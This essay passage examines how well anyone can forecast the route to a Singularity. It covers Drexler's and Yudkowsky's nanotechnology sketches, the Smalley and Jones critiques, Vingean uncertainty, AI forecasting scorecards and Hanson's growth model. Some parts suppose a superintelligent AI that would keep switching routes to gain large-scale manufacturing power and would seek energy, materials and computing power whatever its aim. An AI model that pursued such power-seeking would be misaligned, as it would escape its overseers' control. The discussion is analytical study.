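Yudkowsky's 2008 sketch is a much faster version of Drexler's protein route. In it, an AI's custom-made proteins form a crude machine that follows outside instructions, perhaps sent as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds a better machine.

If this failed, he wrote, the AI would choose another path and keep combining whatever abilities it had until something worked. He suggested existing technologies that might work well with simple protein machines, or electric fields that change the course of chemical reactions in living systems. He then ran out of ideas and wrote, "I don't know. I'm not that smart."

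This makes the forecast of success much harder to refute than the forecast of the route, since a critic who finds a flaw in the protein sketch has dealt with only one possibility. As with Vinge's four ways to superhuman intelligence, the other possibilities add less to the chance of success if they share a weak step. If ten independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Adding a 50 per cent chance of an obstacle that blocks all ten lowers the figure to about 33 per cent.

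| Number of routes | Chance of success with no shared obstacle | Chance of success with a 50% risk of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 33% |
| 30 | 96% | 48% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% |

If the routes share an obstacle, adding more of them cannot raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. In the table, the 10 per cent figure for each route ignores the obstacle. If that figure already allowed for the obstacle, each route would have a 20 per cent chance when the obstacle is absent, and ten routes together would have about a 45 per cent chance overall.

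Each failed route is also evidence about the remaining routes. After five failures, the probability of a shared obstacle rises from 50 to about 63 per cent. A mind that keeps switching routes should gradually become less confident, unless it learns that each failure had a separate cause.

Some obstacles block only one route. If proteins were impossible to design, the direct route would still be open. The step from soft machines to hard ones is a problem for every route that starts in water. If stiff machines jam, or if very few reactions work reliably when a machine pushes molecules together, every route to a diamond nanofactory fails, whoever designs it.

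Yudkowsky's goal for the AI was broader than a diamond nanofactory, though. He wanted it to gain some fast way of building things on a large scale, and treated molecular nanotechnology as one example. The broader goal makes it less likely that a single obstacle would block every route, because machines made entirely of soft materials might also achieve it. But it makes the forecast less informative, since almost any powerful manufacturing technology would count as a success.

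### Smalley and the chemistry

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley thought every route to molecular nanotechnology faced the same obstacle. In 2001 he argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers, he said, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*, introduced four letters in which Drexler and Smalley debated this argument.

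Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while it reacts, so the machine has to position only the molecule, as an enzyme does. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they work in water and can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or titanium. He asked Drexler what chemistry would work without water.

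Drexler said the factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in what he called machine-phase chemistry, and keeping unwanted molecules apart would prevent most side reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work.

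Smalley overstated his point about water, since Alexander Klibanov and others had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. In 2003, the same year as the letters, a Japanese group used only the mechanical force of a microscope tip to pull single atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back. This showed that some reactions of this kind are possible, but the group worked at 78 kelvin (about −195 °C) with one element, and a nanofactory would need many reactions that almost never fail. Smalley also treated Drexler's failure to give a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea can't work. That doesn't follow, because people often can't describe a route that turns out to exist.

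### Jones and the soft alternative

The physicist Richard Jones raised a different objection in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and no broken laws of physics, but he thought Drexler had left many vital components as "black boxes", with a stated function and no worked-out mechanism. He also saw a huge gap between existing tools and the proposed machines, and noted that even supporters disagreed about how to cross it.

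Jones expected surface forces and random thermal motion to cause serious trouble for small rigid machines at ordinary temperatures. In an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted by the Foresight Institute, he explained that water in a cell behaves like thick molasses, its molecules constantly bombard everything, and nearby objects stick together. Proteins work because they are suited to these conditions. He argued that diamond machines would have almost no economic importance if they worked only in a cold vacuum.

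Rintamaki replies that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with several of Jones's criticisms, including positional errors. Drexler's factories also avoid the conditions inside a cell, because their machinery would work in a sealed vacuum. Such a factory can still be useful. Chipmakers carry out many steps in vacuum chambers, and the finished chips work outside them. Jones's objection is much stronger against rigid machines that have to work inside the body, such as Freitas's artificial cells.

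In comments on the blog post, Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that for many uses it doesn't matter much which chemistry the machines use. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who manipulates single atoms, objected that every system would have its own surface chemistry problems, which somebody has to solve before any engineering can start. He knew of no group that had carried out any of the reactions described in *Nanosystems*.

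Jones agrees with part of the argument about routes. He wrote that approaches nobody has yet conceived could undoubtedly work too. In the magazine article, he suggested that people may reach some of the radical goals by routes quite different from the proposed ones, though those routes would be longer. If a diamond nanofactory proved impossible, sophisticated soft machines could still be feasible, and a smarter mind might see much sooner than we would which kind to build.

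### Too few experiments

The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in its review of American nanotechnology research, left the question of feasibility open. The committee accepted that theoretical calculations were possible, but found that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing systems would eventually be, or which research path would best lead to them. In effect, exploratory engineering had not established its lower bound, because the calculations still needed experimental support.

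Drexler's allies took this as encouragement. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasises that the committee wanted experiments and suggested how to do them. Hardly anyone then did those experiments. According to Rintamaki, a research plan that Drexler helped prepare in 2007 went unfunded, and nobody has published an experiment that directly follows up a 2008 theoretical study of diamond assembly by Freitas and Merkle. The slow progress since 1992 is therefore weak evidence of a shared obstacle, because it could also mean that few people tried.

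titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, reviewed what research there was, with help from Moriarty, who had won British government funding to test the idea. titotal covered the technical difficulties, the state of the field and how much machine learning might speed it up, and doubted that even a very capable AI could develop the technology quickly. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the discussion of the post on LessWrong, one critic called this evidence beside the point, since it didn't address the actual disagreement. titotal answered that the post was about one specific method Yudkowsky had proposed, and that the critic could dismiss the evidence only by assuming that technical difficulties don't matter.

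If diamond surfaces are difficult to work with, they will be difficult for a smarter mind too, though it might find a way around the problem. We can infer much less about such a mind from a shortage of grants and researchers. The post by titotal examines one method, so it makes that route look less likely but doesn't show how many others there are.

### How far the routes had got by 2026

Designing proteins did turn out to be easier than predicting the shapes of natural ones, at least at first. In 1988 Lynne Regan and William DeGrado designed a simple protein from scratch, and by 2003 David Baker's group in Seattle had made one with a shape unlike any known from nature. Reliable prediction of natural shapes came in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. Foresight Institute's *De novo protein design space extends far beyond biology* traces this line of work back to Drexler's 1981 paper.

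After 2020, though, predicting protein shapes began to help researchers design proteins. In 2023 Baker's group released RFdiffusion, a shape-prediction program retrained to invent new shapes. Drexler had expected better simulations of how proteins move, and few people in 1981 would have guessed that learning from measured shapes would be enough.

The designs improved quickly. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes designed from scratch that split a type of chemical bond called an ester, using an arrangement of atoms similar to one in natural enzymes. The same year, Sarel Fleishman's group in Israel reported designed enzymes for a reaction that no known natural enzyme has evolved to perform. The best worked about as efficiently as typical natural enzymes do on their own reactions. Earlier designers needed many rounds of laboratory selection to reach that efficiency.

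Progress towards machines has been slower. In 2022 Baker's group made proteins that assemble into an axle inside a ring, like parts of a motor, but the assembly had no fuel to drive rotation in one direction. Most protein designers want medicines, sensors or industrial enzymes, and have little reason to work on Drexler's second generation. Nobody seems to have built a protein machine that can follow instructions to assemble stiff, non-protein parts, which is the step from soft to hard that Jones considered unclear.

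DNA turned out to be the kind of alternative that Drexler had mentioned without naming. Its strands pair by simple rules, so their folding is much easier to predict than that of proteins. Ned Seeman proposed building structures from DNA in 1982 because he wanted a framework to hold other molecules in a crystal. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of viral DNA into flat shapes, including a smiley face, by adding about 200 short strands that pulled it into place. Drexler's general point was right, but Seeman found this route while working on a different problem.

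Rintamaki describes how researchers at IBM spelled out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, but building upwards from a surface has proved much harder than rearranging atoms on it. The most useful results of direct placement have come in electronics, which its supporters didn't emphasise. In December 2025, an Australian group led by Michelle Simmons described an 11-qubit quantum processor based on phosphorus atoms in silicon. To make such devices, they use a microscope tip to remove hydrogen from chosen spots on the surface, then let in a gas whose molecules attach only to those spots through ordinary chemistry.

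So people reached the first landmark on the route Drexler proposed, about as he described it, but largely by methods he hadn't foreseen. They have hardly begun on the later ones. Contrary Research quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that people were still building tools to build the tools to build the tools they would need.

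## What can be predicted about the route of a Singularity

Results are often easier to predict than routes, as Drexler's forecast about designed proteins showed. The gap should be larger for a smarter-than-human mind, because greater skill makes its success more likely and its methods harder to guess. This is called Vingean uncertainty, and the usual example is a chess program that plays better than the people who wrote it.

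### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Its programmers couldn't have predicted its exact moves, because then they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. But they knew it would choose moves that led towards a win, and had good reason to think it would choose well.

Suppose a spectator gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next. If she knows only the rules of chess, she might give each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks every move at random using her probabilities. She is equally unsure where either player will move next, but she should expect Deep Blue to beat nearly anyone and RandomBlue to lose to any competent player.

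A spectator can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves, even though a game consists only of moves. A safe with a ten-digit code shows how this can happen. Suppose one person knows the code and another presses keys at random. An observer who doesn't know the code gives each digit a 10 per cent chance of coming next, whoever is at the keypad. But the safe opens every time for the first person and about once in ten billion tries for the second. The first person's keys match the code, and the observer's probabilities for single keys don't reflect that. Deep Blue's moves similarly tend to match whatever is good in the position. Nothing in chess is hidden, since the rules determine which moves are good, but the spectator can't do the calculation.

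She should also react differently to strange moves. If Deep Blue gives up a rook for no visible reason, it has probably found something she missed, whereas RandomBlue would just have lost a rook. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to Stockfish 17, a modern chess program, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that when a stronger player's move surprises you, you learn something new about the consequences of the rules. That is safe to assume only if the player has a good record in similar positions. After Lee Sedol's surprise move in the fourth game of their match, AlphaGo played several odd moves that were simply mistakes.

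Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not find better moves than hers. A reader's comment on the entry raises another exception, that people could in principle predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a clerk examining one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

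### When the reasoning applies to technology

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To make that prediction, he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough.

The reasoning about Deep Blue applies to a technology only if we know the mind's goal and have reason to think the goal is attainable. With a new technology, whether the goal is attainable is often the main uncertainty. Even a perfect chess player can't win with a lone king against a king and queen, and no amount of intelligence will produce a diamond nanofactory if one can't work. A very dense data store is a safer prediction, because DNA already shows that something close to Feynman's figure is possible.

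Deep Blue's programmers gave it its goal, but nobody may know the goal of a smarter mind so exactly. Some predictions survive this. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could tell that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy, materials and computing power are useful for almost any large project, so a forecaster can expect a smarter mind to seek them, whatever its final aim. (Researchers call this instrumental convergence.)

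A prediction about results can also be too easy to be informative. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball's path is hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another pointed out that if you are 99.9999 per cent sure of something that covers 99.9999 per cent of all possible outcomes, you know nothing. The prediction that Kasparov will beat a particular grandmaster is informative because most ways of moving the pieces would lose. Predicting that a smarter mind will develop advanced technology is much more like predicting where the pinball will end up.

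### A proof of unpredictability

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that people can't accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He argues that if a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

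At most, this argument shows that nobody can predict all of its decisions. Someone who could predict 99 out of 100 need not be as smart as the superintelligence, because the hundredth might be the brilliant one. Chess novices can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a piece, even though they play far worse. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that people may still do better than chance.

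The argument that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions must be equally smart also has to assume a complicated domain and a forecaster who works unaided. It fails in a simple domain such as noughts and crosses. It also fails if the mind has shared information about what it will do. Anyone who read a superintelligence's published construction plans could predict its next step, just as a passenger with a timetable can predict when a bus will come without being able to plan a bus network.

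The difference between exact actions and general descriptions matters more for forecasting a route. "It will use designed proteins" covers countless detailed plans, so a forecaster could be right about it while getting every protein wrong. Yampolskiy himself cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some automata, the only known way to learn exactly what every cell will do is to run the whole system. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler automata could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these. Nobody has shown that a smarter mind's choice of technology can be predicted in general terms like this, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

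Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the surprise should grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but he offers no measurements to support this. If the rule is even roughly right, forecasts should be more accurate for a mind slightly above the human range than for the minds it later designs.

### Where human choices end

People choose the route of a Singularity until the first smarter-than-human mind exists, so the argument that such a mind would find routes people overlook applies in full only after that point.

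The distinction between human designers and AI is less clear when AI systems do some of the research themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures rely on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. The company had not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, so its research had not yet sped up in proportion to the share that Claude led.

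*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, higher estimate from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the causes multiply, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what Anthropic said two months earlier, because METR's range is wide and a recent doubling may not last.

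Other companies describe something similar. *2027*, a post by The Random Archivist in a personal newsletter, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The post also reports that in November OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for its ability to improve AI.

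An AI system can lead a project without choosing its route, though. It may decide a hundred details of the experiments on a training method while people decide that the company will keep training large neural networks. In that case, predicting that the company will use neural networks still means predicting what people will choose, but predicting the details means predicting what the AI will choose. AI has taken over small decisions first, and the share of work that it "leads" doesn't show how far it has taken over large ones.

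### The Plan to Singularity

Some forecasts of the earlier part of the route are old enough to have been tested. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described what he believed was the first complete path to a Singularity. Programmers would create a language called Flare, in which programs could carry notes about how they worked. Volunteers would help build Aicore, an open-source framework for AI, and businesses would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and debug. Their money would create an AI industry. Eventually a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, would learn to understand and improve its own code. The last project would be a "seed AI" that redesigned itself until it surpassed people.

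Yudkowsky wanted all this finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He described 2010 as a probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, chiefly nanotechnological weapons, and not as the most likely date. He also suggested keeping a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement for the finished AI, and he expected the AI to need a couple of days to develop full molecular nanotechnology.

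After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000 to pursue the goal, Yudkowsky added a notice to the plan that much of it had become obsolete. He wrote that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute no longer planned to use open-source development, and that a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. He kept the old route as a fallback. He later changed his mind about the goal as well, and now argues that nobody should build such a machine with anything like present methods.

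Researchers took a different route. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards made for video games, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 a group at Google described the transformer, a type of network that suits language, and companies then trained larger and larger transformers on enormous amounts of text. Yudkowsky had considered something like this and rejected it, writing that creating a mind was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He expected it to take much brilliant, original programming.

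He couldn't have known about the transformer in 1999. But neural networks dated from the 1950s, and by the late 1980s researchers knew how to train ones with several layers. His forecast failed partly because he lacked facts and partly because he misjudged an idea that was already available. A forecaster can make the second kind of mistake even when no smarter-than-human mind is involved, as in this case, where human researchers made the better choice.

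Some of Yudkowsky's general ideas held up well. He called source code the natural domain of AI and expected programming tools to pay for further research. By September 2025, Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million. He also described a time when most programming would consist of telling an AI in ordinary language what you want. But he placed this twelfth of fourteen stages and wrote that there was "no way" it would happen before the self-improving compiler. People now program this way without such a compiler.

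In an appendix, he estimated when several technologies would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put AI and devices linking minds to computers at 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040. For nanotechnology, he had given a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, and had recently brought his middle estimate forward to 2010 or earlier. Nobody has built it yet. His whole plan depended on the need to build AI before nanotechnology, which turned out to be much slower to develop.

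Vinge's list of four ways to superhuman intelligence has proved more accurate than Yudkowsky's sequence. The leading candidate so far is the first, increasingly capable computers, with some help from networks, which supplied the training text. Nobody has come close to creating a superhuman mind through biology. But a list of four broad possibilities is much easier to get right than a sequence of fourteen stages, and it is less useful for deciding what to build or regulate.

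### Forecasts over shorter distances

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a route in which a fictional American company automates programming, uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

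| Item | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Grades like these depend on the grader's choices. The length of programming task that AI systems could complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as one version of the forecast predicted, and 0.66 times as fast as the group's original published curve, which contained an error. A reader complained that the scenario predicted "frequently" updated models without saying how often. The group admitted that some of its correct predictions were easy.

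By August progress looked faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They counted the section on mid-2026 as more of a miss, because China did not seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that one important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research, was five months ahead of the scenario. Within the previous nine months, the group had reported that reality was well behind the scenario.

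In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his middle estimate for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would exist before 2029. In November he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Since August, AI Futures Project has assumed in these forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development, so a law or an agreed pause could make them wrong even if the group was right about the technology.

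The route changed much less than the dates did. Programming came first, AI research followed, and revenue grew quickly. But companies were already on this route when the group described it, so this is a fairly weak test. Kokotajlo did better over a longer period with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress he published in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right, although AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024. The blog's writer co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

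Large language models already existed in 2021, so Kokotajlo was extrapolating from a technology already under development, while Yudkowsky had tried to predict which technology would lead to a Singularity before anyone had started building it. That difference probably explains more of their results than any difference in method, and it counts against using Kokotajlo's success as evidence about technologies that no one has begun to build.

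Another well-known forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, had mixed results. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its predictions. It rates three as on track, two as still open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

A single wrong number can also ruin a careful forecast. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one comment quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of when AI would arrive. Her forecasts of company spending and the price of computing were close, but she assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by about 30 per cent a year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, that is the difference between multiplying efficiency by 3.7 and by 243. Her estimate came mainly from a study of AlexNet's task, where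 researchers had already found the easy improvements.

### What people expect afterwards

Nobody can yet check forecasts of the later part of the route, and Vinge thought little of it could be forecast. He said that writers who tried to describe future technology felt "an opaque wall across the future". This is often called the event-horizon view, after the boundary of a black hole, because no signal from inside that boundary can reach an observer outside. It is a strong position about the details of what happens next, but Vinge's own predictions show that he didn't think everything beyond the wall was unknowable.

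Others who expected an intelligence explosion thought people could predict some of its results. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of space colonisation that spread at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that people could predict the final state of the world from the values of whoever created the first superintelligence. He thought few sets of values were likely to be influential at that moment, leaving only a few plausible outcomes, each with as much as possible of whatever its creators valued.

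That assumes the creators succeed in giving a machine their values, which is a difficult problem. Bostrom's prediction about colonisation depends less on this assumption, because matter and energy from other stars would help with most large goals. Neither prediction includes which engines the spacecraft would use. Bostrom was confident about the outcome but said almost nothing about the route to it, which is appropriate under Vingean uncertainty.

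The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, recommended starting with what the laws of physics exclude. This gives fewer but safer predictions. For example, a forecaster can predict that a smarter mind's power station will obey Carnot's limit on efficiency, whatever fuel it burns, without knowing anything about the mind's values.

The economist Robin Hanson preferred to extrapolate from the history of growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he divided human history into periods of roughly steady growth. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every quarter of a million years, and the farming economy doubled about every 900 years. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each new period made growth roughly 60 to 250 times faster. If another change did the same, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Even at the slower rate,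 it would grow 16-fold in a year.

Hanson's method doesn't require knowing how the new economy works, which is an advantage when the route is unknown. But it relies on only two earlier changes and on very rough estimates of prehistoric population. In a 2008 online debate, he argued that people should trust patterns that had held in many past cases more than untested theories about one clever machine. Yudkowsky replied that a mind able to redesign itself was too different from anything in the record. The two earlier changes are only weak evidence for settling this disagreement.

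Hanson also expected the next change to come from copying human brains into computers, and he described the resulting society in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). So far, language models have advanced much further than brain copying. His growth estimate could still turn out right, because it doesn't depend on which machines do the work.

For the later part of the route, growth rates give some guidance on speed, and goals and physical limits give some on results. Nobody has comparable evidence about which devices will be built in what order. On that question, Vinge's wall, the view that we can't predict what happens, is the most reasonable of these views, at least until someone produces a prediction method with a record of success.

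### Whether "it would find a way" can be refuted

Critics make the serious complaint that the argument about routes is hard to disprove. If a critic shows that one route fails, a supporter can say that a smarter mind would find another, and if a real system fails, that it wasn't smart enough. In *AI #197*, an issue of the newsletter TheZvi, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain abilities that people weren't considering in advance, and that anyone with a fixed list of what it will do is reasoning from a bad premise. He may be right, but no single case of AI falling short could show that he is wrong.

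The bare claim that a better route exists has the same weakness because, as Popper noted, nobody can refute a statement that something exists somewhere by searching a finite number of places. But the claim about routes becomes testable once its supporter names a goal, the resources available and a deadline. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a particular AI system, using one laboratory, will double the energy a battery stores per kilogram within two years, and another gives 20 per cent. If we initially find them equally credible and the system fails, we should cut the probability we give the first forecaster's view from 50 to 20 per cent. A supporter who won't give a probability can't lose credibility this way, and shouldn't gain any if the system succeeds.

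A fairer test of the argument would compare routes as well as results. Before the system started, battery experts would list every promising route they could and seal the list. Judges would later check whether the system had used a listed route and whether it had beaten the experts' best proposal. If more and more capable systems kept choosing listed routes, the argument would be a poor guide for forecasters, even if the systems were very fast. If they chose unlisted routes but did no better than the experts, premise 2 would look weaker. AlphaEvolve's attempts at matrix multiplication were a small test of that premise, and it did better than people on some matrix sizes.

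Evidence could also show that extra intelligence stops helping. The strongest chess programs draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers now make them start from unbalanced positions to get decisive results. If each new generation of AI systems improved less on the last one's engines or drugs, even though those designs were still well short of any physical limit, we should suspect that few better routes remain that anyone can reach. Premise 4 would lose support if better systems needed as many experiments for each success as worse ones.

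A failure by today's systems is weak evidence against the argument, which concerns a mind far above the human range, but twenty years of failures by systems that outperformed human experts at everything else would be strong evidence. Observers also have to count the failures, which, as Tao complained, people rarely announce.

### How to forecast under these conditions

A forecaster can treat a detailed route as one possibility and keep some probability for routes that nobody has described. Suppose she thinks a technology has a 70 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years, with 25 percentage points for a protein route, 15 for a route through microscope tips and 30 for something else. If chemists then show that the protein route can't work, for a reason that affects no other route, her estimate falls from 70 to 60 per cent. If she had allowed only for the two named routes, it would have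 fallen from 40 to 20 per cent. The share for "something else" is a matter of judgement, and the record of the Plan to Singularity suggests that people make it too small when work on a route hasn't begun.

Adding detail to a forecast should lower its probability, but people often judge the detailed version more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States was to break off relations with the Soviet Union the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because the break alone is at least as likely as the invasion and the break together. A story about a Singularity also sounds more likely than it is when each step seems to explain the next. If a story has ten steps, each 90 per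 cent likely given the earlier ones, the probability that all ten happen is about 35 per cent.

Detailed scenarios are still useful to compare with actual events, provided that nobody mistakes them for the most likely future. The AI Futures Project could measure its errors because it had committed to numbers and dates, and it then used the measured pace to adjust its later forecasts. That is much harder to do with a vague prediction that AI will transform society.

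Forecasts are safer when they rest on lower bounds and physical limits, which don't depend on guessing what a smarter mind will think of. A smarter mind can at least copy any device that works in the laboratory today, so that device's performance is a lower bound. An exploratory calculation like Drexler's can also suggest a lower bound, but it deserves less confidence until somebody has tested the difficult parts. A physical limit such as Carnot's or Shannon's sets an upper bound. With both bounds, a forecaster can often say how good a technology might become without saying how it works. The range may be wide, and she has to check that the physical limit applies to every possible design. The filament lamp's limit, for example, didn't apply to every kind of lamp.

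A forecaster should keep her ignorance of the route separate from her confidence about speed. A beginner who plays Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without knowing whether it will take 25 moves or 60. Similarly, the claim that a smarter mind "will find a better way" is no reason to expect that way to take a week instead of ten years. To predict the speed, she needs evidence such as how many rounds of experiment the work requires, how long each one takes and how many laboratories the mind controls. The opposite mistake is to assume that the fastest route people know is the fastest possible.
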